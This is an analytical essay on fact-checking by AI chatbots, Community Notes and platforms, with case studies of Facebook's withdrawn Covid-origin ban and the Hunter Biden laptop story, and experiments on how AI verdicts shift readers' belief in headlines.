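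The second check was whether Democrats were overrepresented among the volunteers. If they were, they could have produced the imbalance in proposed notes by flagging their opponents. But the imbalance should then have been smaller among notes rated helpful, because the bridging requirement prevents Democrats from approving a note alone. Instead, the share of notes on Republicans' posts rose from 60 percent of those proposed to 70 percent of those rated helpful. This is good evidence against the idea that partisan volunteers caused the gap, as long as the algorithm correctly separates the two camps.

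*Request a Note* (2025) warns that the gap in who gets flagged may still reflect partisan choices about what to check. It also cites research showing that volunteers often choose posts that are easy to verify or that repeat claims professional fact-checkers have already examined, so a record built from their choices contains mostly easy cases.

If every helpful note on a Democrat's post was right, 57 percent of the helpful notes on Republicans' posts would have to be wrong for errors to explain the gap between the two totals. Even if attention explains the entire difference in proposed notes, 35 percent of the helpful notes on Republicans' posts would have to be wrong to equalise the success rates. Errors on that scale are hard to believe because raters from both camps accepted the notes. Differences in note quality could account for some of the gap, but the most likely explanation for much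 of it is that the Republicans' posts that volunteers examined were misleading more often.

The gap also varied by subject. Republicans wrote 81.9 percent of the posts about health that had helpful notes, compared with 73.3 percent for politics and 63.7 percent for the economy. A single platform-wide figure would be a poor guide to what a fair classifier should flag on any one subject.

### Requests to Grok and Perplexity

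Fact-checking requests to chatbots on X provide another record. Users choose the posts, and an AI model gives the verdict. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service with its own bot on X. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues found a higher share, about 18 percent, but their sample covered only Grok's first three months in X's threads and included every language.

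In a thread about the study, Rand reported that Republicans were 59 percent more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16 percent more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Yet users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which were about twice as likely to be the subject of a request. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts, which is notable in Grok's case because Musk's company built it and Republicans use it more.

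The number of requests is weak evidence about who spreads falsehoods. Republicans' posts may have reached more people, and a person who asks about a post may want confirmation that it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They used Anthropic's model Claude to classify Grok's replies and checked some of the results by hand. Among 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. An automated system that treated a burst of requests as a sign of misinformation would therefore often flag accurate posts.

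The share of examined posts that the bots called inaccurate is more informative, but only if the bots judge well. On posts that both bots rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6 percent of the time. On 13.6 percent, one called the claim true and the other called it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third. Because Republicans lean toward Grok and Democrats toward Perplexity, the two sides will sometimes get opposite answers about the same post.

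Renault and co-authors also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. The Grok bot that X users consulted agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Grok-4, a model the same company already sold, was more reliable than the Grok bot. When the researchers queried it directly through the developer interface, it matched the fact-checkers' rate of 64 percent.

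A September 2026 version of the study, which added Hause Lin and Gordon Pennycook as authors, revised several of these figures. Wack and Warren report that it counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts, each rated by three fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The model looks almost as good as the fact-checkers in this comparison, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less than they did on the first 100 posts. Even a model that copied one fact-checker exactly would disagree with the other two on about 40 percent of the posts.

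*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that in an early version of the study, the bots called true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. In some of these conflicts, the bot and the note may each be right about a different part of the post. When Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4 percent of the notes addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail without disputing the main claim.

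The bots and Community Notes are not fully independent of each other either. Grok sometimes reads the note under a post before it answers, as it did with the fake airport video, so its finding that Republicans' posts are more often inaccurate supports the Community Notes finding less than a separate investigation would. The Republican-only ratings of news sites are stronger support because they did not come from an AI model or a fact-checker.

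The same study included a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans on how these verdicts affect readers. Reading an AI fact-check moved participants' beliefs toward the verdict, with effects comparable in size to those in studies of professional fact-checking. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's verdicts but not to Perplexity's. Trust in Grok was also highly polarised.

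Rand called this a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". The result suggests that a verdict's influence depends partly on the brand attached to it, even if the text is the same. The study mainly measured whether beliefs became more accurate, which is possible only when the correct answer is known. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, an equally persuasive verdict could move readers toward a conclusion that nobody has established.

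### Disputes that leave no verdict

X's volunteers can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing under the post, so the record of displayed notes contains only verdicts that posts are misleading. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes defending posts in their sample. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that flagged a post (60.6 against 50.0 percent of ratings), but X displayed none of them. To an ordinary reader, a post that volunteers have defended therefore looks the same as one that nobody has checked.

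Most attempts to flag a post also fail. In the 2025 study, only 9 percent of proposed notes reached helpful status. The rest include bad notes on true posts, good notes that too few people rated, and notes on which the two camps disagreed. Notes on contested claims probably fall into this last group more often than notes on simple fabrications do.

The breakdown by topic in Wack and Warren's sample fits that explanation. Volunteers wrote at least one note on 20.2 percent of the posts about politics and government, compared with 15.6 percent of all posts. But X displayed a note on only 2.7 percent of the political posts, compared with 3.3 percent overall. So among posts with any note, about 13 percent of the political ones had a note that won enough agreement to be displayed, compared with about 21 percent overall.

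An average difference between the parties can't show that the verdict on a particular contested claim is right. Suppose a tenth of the helpful notes on Republicans' posts in the 2025 study concerned contested claims and were all unjustified, while every note on a Democrat's post was correct. Removing the unjustified notes would reduce the gap from 2.3 to about 2.1, so the study's conclusion would hardly change. Yet about 1,366 posts would have carried a correction that the evidence did not support. Someone who objects to one of those corrections deserves an answer based on the evidence about that claim, which the average doesn't provide.

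The researchers don't claim to have settled individual cases. Renault and colleagues treat the helpful rating as a proxy for whether a post was misleading, and Mosleh and colleagues don't rule out bias by the platforms. Politicians and companies are mistaken when they treat a gap in flags as proof of censorship, or a gap in misinformation sharing as proof that a platform's judgments were fair.

A better test would start with a random sample of widely viewed posts from each side, so that checkers could not choose their targets. Reviewers from both parties would judge the posts without seeing who wrote them, and could mark the evidence as unsettled. Researchers could then run a classifier on the same posts and see whether it flagged one side's true or unsettled claims more often than the other's. Some political cues would remain in the text, and reviewers would still disagree about some posts,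 but the study would record those disagreements.

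## Verdicts that platforms later withdrew

Platforms occasionally withdraw a verdict, and these individual cases can sometimes reveal what averages over thousands of posts can't. The best-known example concerns the origin of Covid-19. Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made for 107 days in 2021, then stopped. People made the decisions that mattered, and the claim Facebook banned was not quite the one scientists had reopened, so the reversal doesn't prove that machines should not judge truth or that the virus came from a laboratory.

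### How the question closed and reopened

In February 2020, The Lancet, a medical journal, published a short letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited published studies of the virus's genome but did not distinguish between an engineered virus and a natural one that had escaped by accident. The letter did not mention that Peter Daszak, the zoologist who organised it, had for years funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The Lancet later added a statement of competing interests, as Times Higher Education reported.

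The scientific case followed in March 2020, when Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues argued from the genome in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* that nobody had designed the virus. The part of the virus that attaches to human cells works well, but in a way that earlier computer analyses had not predicted, so a designer relying on those analyses would have been unlikely to choose it. A designer would also probably have started from a viral genome that laboratories already used, and this virus matched none of them.

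Andersen and colleagues considered accidental release separately, acknowledging that the original SARS virus had escaped from laboratories. They asked whether the new virus could have adapted while scientists grew it in cells or animals. They thought this unlikely, partly because pangolins carried viruses with a nearly identical attachment region, and partly because nobody had described the necessary starting virus or experiments. That last argument is weak if a laboratory left some of its work unpublished. They concluded that no laboratory scenario was plausible, but also that it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove" the remaining theories, and that more data could change the balance of evidence.

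Facebook's rule came eleven months later, on February 8, 2021, when the company announced that it would remove more "debunked" claims after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others. One such claim was that Covid-19 "is man-made or manufactured". Accounts, pages and groups that kept sharing these claims could be removed from the platform. The announcement is in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that Facebook kept extending as its policy changed.

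In March, a joint report by Chinese and international experts called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the experts had not examined the possibility well enough. In May, 18 scientists made the same complaint in the journal Science. Their letter, *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021), pointed out that only 4 of the report's 313 pages dealt with a laboratory accident. It said that accidental release and animal spillover "both remain viable", and did not favour either. Jesse Bloom, who helped to organise the letter, said in Fred Hutch's *Understanding the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) that the existing evidence was insufficient to know what had happened.

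President Biden then ordered the US intelligence agencies to investigate the origin of COVID-19, and on May 26, 2021, Facebook dropped its rule against claims that the virus was man-made. Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, linked the reversal to Biden's order and the scientists' letter. Facebook cited "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts.

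Neither Facebook's notice nor the letter in Science contained new evidence about the virus. According to Bloom and colleagues, the joint report had not found clear support for either theory. The main change since February was that prominent scientists and a president were now treating the question as open. Michael Hand considers a question open if reason permits more than one answer, and by that test accidental release was probably an open question in February too. Facebook had relied on the agreement of health authorities, and when that agreement weakened, the company had little else to justify the ban.

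Experts' opinions kept shifting in both directions. Charles Calisher, the first signatory of the Lancet letter, said in June 2021 that a laboratory origin was more likely. *New Analysis Reveals Fresh Clues About The Origins Of COVID-19* (Doucleff, 2021) reports that Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who had signed the letter in Science, backed away from the laboratory theory within two months. A classifier trained on either man's opinion could have been out of date before training finished.

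### Several theories under one name

People use "lab leak" for several theories that differ on two points: where the virus came from and how it reached people.

| Version | Source of the virus | Route to people | Covered by "man-made or manufactured"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal spillover | Nature | Contact with infected animals | No |
| Escape of a natural virus | Nature | Laboratory accident | No |
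| Escape after laboratory growth | Nature, then changes while scientists grew it in cells or animals | Laboratory accident | Unclear |
| Engineered virus | Deliberate genetic modification | Accident or deliberate release | Yes |

Read literally, Facebook's rule never banned the claim that a researcher had caught a natural bat virus at work, but many people understood it more broadly. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described it as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus had "emerged from a laboratory". Users who believed that may have kept quiet about accidental release even though the wording allowed it. Facebook's fact-checking partners could also rate claims outside the removal list, including claims about an accident, and a "false" rating led to a warning and demotion.

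It is harder to establish how moderators applied the wording. In its announcements, Facebook did not say how many posts it removed under this rule or break them down by version of the theory. A post such as "It came out of that lab in Wuhan" fits three of the four versions in the table, so a person or a model had to guess which one the writer meant. If most of the removed posts in a model's training data mentioned the Wuhan laboratory, the model might well treat any mention of the laboratory as a violation.

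Facebook's reversal did not fit its justification well. The scientists had asked for an investigation into whether the virus was released accidentally. Facebook's rule covered claims of an accidental release only if they also said the virus was man-made. Facebook responded by allowing the claim that the virus was man-made, which had less support. It could have kept its ban on that claim and stated that users could discuss an accidental release, although users and moderators might have struggled with the difference.

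Professional fact-checkers had a similar problem. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its worst rating, Pants on Fire, to a virologist's claim that the coronavirus was man-made. It withdrew the article on May 17, 2021, saying scientists now disputed its sources' assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. PolitiFact said it considered the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute, which was reasonable, but none of its six ratings could express that.

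### Where the question stands in late 2026

Most virologists who study the origins of pandemics favour animal spillover. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) summarises the main evidence. Two 2022 papers in *Science* found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and a 2024 study in *Cell* placed the virus and animals susceptible to it in the same part of the market. Worobey, who worked on these papers, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory outbreak would produce such a cluster by coincidence. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and much of the early data came from the Chinese government.

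The WHO's 27-member advisory group reached a similar view after more than three years of work. It found that the weight of the available evidence suggests spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal, but said it could not fully evaluate the alternatives. According to WHO (2025), China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Tedros said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration. Health Policy Watch reports that the group assessed deliberate manipulation separately from a laboratory accident and called the manipulation hypothesis "largely unsupported".

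US intelligence agencies are more divided. *The Question of the Origins of COVID-19 and the Ends of Science* describes an earlier National Intelligence Council assessment, which concluded, with varying confidence, that the virus was neither a weapon nor genetically engineered and that natural exposure to an infected animal was the most likely cause. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have leaned toward a laboratory origin, with low or moderate confidence. In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US infectious diseases institute, of steering the agencies away from the lab leak theory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. Even if the accusation is right, it concerns how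 the agencies reached their views and is only indirect evidence of where the virus came from.

The US administration treats a lab leak as the settled origin of Covid-19. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", and Michigan Public reports that it replaced government websites that had provided information about the disease. By contrast, in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), scientists who worked on the "Proximal origin" paper accuse journalists of false balance, or presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

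The published evidence favours spillover from animals, so a report that gave each theory equal weight would be misleading. But calling a laboratory accident debunked would also be misleading while the records needed to check it are missing. Facebook's reversal in 2021 showed that it had treated an open question as settled. The reversal was not evidence that the virus came from a laboratory, and most of the research since then has favoured spillover.

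A platform may be right to leave up a claim that is probably false. In a 2024 survey of 168 experts, most of them epidemiologists and virologists, the average respondent gave a 21 percent chance that COVID-19 originated in a laboratory accident. If a platform accepts that figure, the claim is 79 percent likely to be false, and a platform that removes only claims at least 90 percent likely to be false should leave the post up. A platform that considered removing a true claim and leaving up a false one equally harmful would remove it. Facebook staff could therefore have thought a laboratory leak unlikely and still judged the ban a mistake, if they considered suppressing a true claim harmful enough.

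### What software did

People, not a model, judged that the virus was natural. Scientists wrote the papers, officials advised Facebook, and employees wrote the rule and later withdrew it. Software probably helped find posts that broke the rule, but Facebook did not disclose how much of the removal was automatic.

Facebook disclosed how far its matching software had spread warning notices. In March 2020 it put warnings on about 40 million posts about Covid-19 based on around 4,000 articles, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. In April it put warnings on about 50 million posts based on 7,500 articles. At those rates, a single mistaken article would put a wrong warning on thousands of posts before anyone reconsidered it.

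The case is therefore poor evidence about how well classifiers judge claims, because no classifier had to judge this one. It is better evidence that a classifier's measured accuracy depends on its labels. A model that removed all "man-made" posts and only those would have scored 100 percent against Facebook's rule on May 25, 2021. The next day, all those removals would have counted as errors, although neither the model nor the posts had changed. Better detection could not have prevented the mistake and would have made it affect more posts.

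A written rule has an advantage over a model's verdict because people can see it change. Facebook's rule had a start date, an end date and a stated reason, so critics could object to it and historians can study it. The company did not say whether it would restore the posts it had removed or cancel penalties on the accounts behind them, but people knew what to ask for. If a chatbot had told users in February 2021 that the laboratory accident theory was debunked and in June that it was possible, there might have been no announcement. A new model version or different search results could have changed the answer, and the people who received the old one would not have heard about it.

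### The New York Post's laptop story

Another reversal began on October 14, 2020, when the New York Post published emails that it said came from Hunter Biden's laptop. The newspaper presented them as evidence that his father, Joe Biden, then running for president, had met an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company that employed Hunter. Twitter blocked users from posting links to the story and locked the newspaper's account. Facebook reduced the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers to review it.

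Neither company had established that the story was false. Twitter relied on a rule against distributing hacked material. It changed the rule within two days, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called restricting the story a mistake. Facebook's restriction lasted about a week. In a letter to Congress in August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company should not have demoted the story and no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

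Later evidence supported part of the story. In 2022 security experts working for the Washington Post authenticated thousands of emails on a copy of the laptop's drive, though they could not verify most of the data. Federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. In October 2020 former intelligence officials had suggested that the emails looked like a Russian operation. They acknowledged that they had no evidence of this, and none has emerged since. But genuine emails do not by themselves establish that Joe Biden acted corruptly, which is what many readers on both sides cared about. As with the origin of the virus, one headline combined several claims that needed different evidence.

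Facebook banned the "man-made" claim because it believed experts had settled the matter, whereas both companies restricted the laptop story as a precaution, before anyone had reached a verdict. Caution was understandable, since Russian agents had hacked and leaked Democratic emails during the 2016 campaign. But the election was 20 days away, so a week's delay used up about a third of the time voters had left to consider the story. The same delay can do much more harm just before a vote than during a slow scientific debate.

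People also made these decisions. The closest automated equivalent is Meta's demotion of posts based only on a software prediction. A scoop from a single newspaper, with documents nobody else has seen, may look very much like a fabrication to such a system. Its developers could not fix this by improving its knowledge of the facts, because almost nobody has the facts on the first day.

### A disputed verdict that held

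The list that Facebook published on February 8, 2021 also included the claim that vaccines are "toxic, dangerous or cause autism". The autism claim has been politically disputed for years, and the dispute has since reached the top of the US government. The website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long said that vaccines do not cause autism, but in November 2025 the CDC changed the page to say that this statement was not based on evidence.

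The verdict has nevertheless held up. Researchers in several countries have compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children and found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated. A 2019 Danish study followed 657,461 children and found no increased risk of autism from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The CDC's change to its page does not affect these results. They also do not settle whether a platform should remove posts about autism. The word "dangerous" was too vague for the list, because vaccines do have rare serious side effects.

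Facebook called both claims debunked, but a careful reader in February 2021 could have seen that the evidence against the autism claim was stronger. Several research teams had tested that claim directly on large numbers of children, and others could repeat their work. The origin of the virus was a single past event, most of the relevant records were in one country's hands, and the best-known paper against a laboratory origin said that new data could change the picture. A verdict based on repeatable tests is much less likely to need withdrawing, and a platform can reasonably expect its moderators, or a model, to recognize that difference without hindsight.

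The CDC's change also shows that systems that look up answers on official websites can follow an institution's position rather than the evidence. A model that ranked government pages as the most reliable sources could have changed its verdict on autism in November 2025, and might now report a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as established because the White House does. If it had relied on health authorities in 2020, it would have labelled a laboratory accident a conspiracy theory.

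### Why remembered cases mislead

People remember reversals because they are news, whereas there is usually nothing to report when a verdict holds. In a hypothetical example, fact-checkers issue 10,000 verdicts and later withdraw 1 percent of them. If the public remembers one in five of the withdrawn verdicts and one in a thousand of the others, it will remember about 20 reversals and 10 verdicts that held. Two-thirds of the verdicts it remembers will be reversals, even though 99 percent of all verdicts stood. Any large difference in memorability has a similar effect.

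Facebook looks reckless if an account covers only the lab leak claim from its list, and prudent if it covers only the autism claim. Facebook withdrew one of the four examples in its announcement, but that doesn't imply a 25 percent error rate, because it picked the four as illustrations from a longer list.

Counting reversals can also make fact-checkers look more accurate than they are. A wrong verdict may stand for years if nobody with the right evidence sees it, and a warning or demotion makes it less likely that such a person will. An outlet that corrects 1 percent of its articles has a true error rate of 2 percent if it catches half of its mistakes, and 10 percent if it catches a tenth. A high correction rate may mean that an outlet is careless or that it takes complaints seriously. Many corrections fix a date or a name without changing the verdict, so a useful count would have to separate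 those from changes of rating.

PolitiFact and Snopes almost never truly contradict each other, which suggests that outright mistakes about clear facts are rare. But the two outlets would have made the same mistake about the origin of COVID-19 if they had relied on the same virologists in 2020.

Withdrawals can also distort the data that researchers use. When PolitiFact took down its "man-made" article, it said it was removing the article from its database. A dataset collected before then would give an open question a confident "Pants on Fire" label, and a model trained on it would learn a verdict that PolitiFact no longer defends. A dataset collected afterwards might omit the claim, and so contain fewer of the cases in which fact-checkers turned out to be overconfident. Researchers would do better to keep such items, with the date and reason for each change.

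A fairer estimate would start from a random sample of old verdicts, including those nobody has challenged. Reviewers who did not know the original rating would reinvestigate each claim using today's evidence. They should also record whether the original verdict was justified at the time, because a fact-checker can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong.

### Replaying a past date

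A replay test would apply the same idea to a model. Researchers would choose a past date, give the model only the evidence that existed then, and ask for a verdict and a probability on each claim. They would then compare its answers with what people learned later. The test should include claims whose original verdicts held up as well as claims whose verdicts proved wrong, because otherwise a model could pass by doubting every official statement. Ideally, the claims would be drawn at random from everything in dispute on that date.

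Given the evidence available on February 8, 2021, a good model would have rejected a link between vaccines and autism with high confidence. It would have said that the virus was unlikely to have been engineered, and that most published experts doubted a laboratory accident but could not exclude one. Rejecting all three claims with equal confidence would have repeated Facebook's mistake. Treating all three as open questions would also have been a mistake, and possibly a more harmful one.

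Simple accuracy would miss some of this, so the test should also score the probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the model gives to a claim being false, and o is 1 if the claim turns out to be false and 0 if it turns out to be true. Lower is better. Suppose 100 claims all look doubtful on the chosen date and 20 of them later prove true. A model that gives every claim a 99 percent chance of being false scores 0.196, and a model that gives every claim 80 percent scores 0.160. Both would have called all 100 claims false and been right 80 times, but the second model had a better idea of how often it would be wrong.

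The hard part is keeping out later knowledge. A model trained in 2026 has read about Facebook's reversal, and telling it to imagine it is February 2021 does not remove what it has learned. Models that finished training before 2021 don't have this problem, but they are so much weaker that researchers would learn little about current systems from their failures. Researchers could train a capable new model only on text from before that date, but this would be expensive and would require reliable dates for a huge number of documents.

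Web pages are not reliably dated either. Facebook first published Rosen's post on April 16, 2020, for example, but the same page now opens with the reversal of May 2021. A search tool that filtered by original publication date would let the model see that reversal. The replay would need archived copies of each page as it looked on the chosen day, including pages that have since disappeared.

Researchers have already built parts of this design. AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of real claims for testing fact-checking systems, was designed to avoid evidence published after the claim. The November 2026 study of multilingual evidence used older models so that their training data would not contain the answers. These precautions stop a model from finding or recalling the answer. A full replay would add claims whose accepted answer later changed, and check whether the model had assigned lower confidence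 to its verdicts on those claims than to the verdicts that held.

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by recording several models' verdicts on today's disputed claims, along with the evidence each model retrieved, and leaving the file untouched for five years. The models could not have read about reversals that had not yet happened. However, the results would take years to arrive, the models would be old by then, and some claims would still have no answer. The origin of Covid-19 may be one of them. A Brier score cannot be calculated for such claims because it requires a known outcome, but reviewers could still judge whether a model had accurately described the evidence available on the day it answered.

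## Experiments on people who read AI verdicts

The harm from a wrong verdict depends partly on whether readers believe it. Researchers have studied this by showing people political headlines with and without an AI model's verdict, then asking what they believe.

### Measuring discernment

A warning can lower belief in a false headline simply by making people suspicious of everything. Researchers therefore ask about true headlines too, and calculate

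discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed.

Someone who believes 60 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones has a discernment of 30 points. If a warning lowers both figures by 10 points, discernment stays at 30, so the reader has become warier but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

A model that is usually right can still lower readers' discernment, which is the gap between their average belief in true headlines and in false ones. Suppose a model checks equal numbers of true and false headlines and is wrong about 15 percent of them. It flags 90 percent of the false headlines, but readers already doubted most of these, so average belief in false headlines falls only from 30 to 28 percent. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the true headlines, and belief in those drops by 20 points, which lowers average belief in true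 headlines from 60 to 56 percent. Discernment falls from 30 to 28 points.

### ChatGPT's fact-checks in 2023

In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search, whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. Half of the headlines were true, and half favored one party and half the other.

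| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

When ChatGPT gave a definite answer, it was right 21 times out of 25. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, counts every "unsure" as a mistake and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 percent.

The experiment had 2,159 American participants. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's reply below each one, some could choose to open the reply, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

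ChatGPT's replies did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Among people who had to see the replies, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9). The effects were clearer for two kinds of reply. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when its verdict was uncertain.

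Because everybody saw all 40 headlines, these effects can be added. A 12.8-point drop on a fifth of the true headlines lowers discernment by about 2.6 points, and a 9.1-point rise on a tenth of the false ones lowers it by another 0.9. These six headlines therefore account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. False positives lowered discernment more because there were more of them and each had a larger effect on readers.

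The analysis by type of verdict was exploratory and relied on four true headlines and two false ones. A different pair of false headlines might have given a different result for "unsure". ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that mistake.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. This is a poor comparison of human and AI fact-checks, because accuracy and format could explain the whole difference. The human fact-checks were always right, began with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected that group's answers a year later.

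When people could choose whether to open ChatGPT's replies about headlines, they were more likely to believe the false headlines whose replies they opened, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled those headlines false. This doesn't show that the replies misled them, because people chose which ones to open. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have already made up their minds and wanted to see whether ChatGPT's answer matched theirs.

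### Chatbots with a political slant

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.1 with live web search. They built a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one by limiting which news outlets each could search and instructing each to reflect an ideology. Participants rated their trust in eight recent headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 Americans used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 chose one chatbot for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

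| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

In the first study, a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered readers' trust about as much as a right one raised it, so definite verdicts on true headlines would raise trust on average only if more than about 51 percent of them were right. The newer chatbots were well above that threshold, correctly labeling between 80 and 91 percent of true headlines. ChatGPT in 2023 was below it, with three right verdicts and four wrong. This difference in accuracy probably explains much of why the newer chatbots helped and the older one didn't, although the two experiments used different scales.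 He and colleagues also point to web search, fresher headlines and live conversation instead of screenshots.

The verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas ChatGPT's uncertain replies had raised belief in them. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often included phrases such as "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support, while "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. Other research has measured whether people rely on the AI. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes one study in which cues such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to check for themselves, and another in which such cues made users rely less on wrong suggestions.

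Chatbots changed readers' minds even when their politics opposed the readers' own. For true headlines in the first study, trust rose only negligibly more when the chatbot had been built to match the reader's side (Cliff's delta = 0.11). This means that if one picked a rating change at random from each group, the one from the matching group would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. Opposition mattered mainly when the headline was also far from the reader's politics. Then trust in a correctly labeled true headline rose less if the chatbot seemed politically distant than if it seemed moderately close. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

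The second study provides little evidence about chatbots with opposing political leanings because few participants chose one. About 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If people choose their fact-checkers the same way outside the laboratory, a chatbot's ability to persuade political opponents will matter less.

Both studies probably overstate the benefits. No group rated the headlines twice without consulting a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants who guessed what the researchers expected. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had to cite such sites where possible, so they could often find the answer there. Participants also gave their second ratings straight after the conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such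 conversations built no lasting discernment skills.

### Conflicting results on conservatives

In April 2026, University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* summarized two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw posts about topics such as climate change, vaccines and immigration, with a fact-check attributed to an AI system, one attributed to a person, or none. The paper on the experiments is forthcoming in MIS Quarterly, and Shan's CV lists a working version titled *The differential impact of AI vs. human fact-checkers*. A dissertation, *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (Shan, 2024), describes what appear to be the same two experiments, which also varied the reputation of the account that posted the news.

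The summary's title overstates the result. Among progressives, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, while conservatives reacted about equally to both. The two kinds of fact-check could still both have worked on conservatives. The sample was also small for this comparison, with an average of at most about 93 people per group after dividing it between two countries and two political camps.

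Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, reached a different result on the same comparison. Republicans used a simulated social media feed containing posts that endorsed real, mostly false statements by Donald Trump. Among the 1,209 people in the analysis, AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Fact-checking labels as a whole cut engagement with misleading posts by a modest 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent.

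| Study | What readers saw | Result for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shan | News from 2020 and 2022, with AI or human fact-checks | AI and human fact-checks had about the same effect |
| Hegemann | Posts endorsing Trump's statements, with various labels | AI labels reduced engagement more than fact-checkers' labels |
| He and colleagues | Recent headlines, with live chatbots | Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones |
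| DeVerna and colleagues | Headlines with ChatGPT's replies | Little sign that a headline's political slant changed the main results |

Only the first two studies conflict, because the other two did not compare AI labels with human labels on the same verdicts. Several differences could explain the conflict. Hegemann studied only Republicans, who may differ from people in Britain and the United States who call themselves conservative. Hegemann also measured whether people reacted to, reposted or commented on a post, which they may do without believing it. A fact-checker who contradicts Trump may also look more partisan to a Republican than one who corrects a story about taxes.

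The results may also depend on when the experiments were run. The US and British experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so the "AI" named on a label was less familiar than it is now. Hegemann mentions a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Attitudes may have changed since then, but nobody has run the same experiment with the same headlines before and after chatbots became common.

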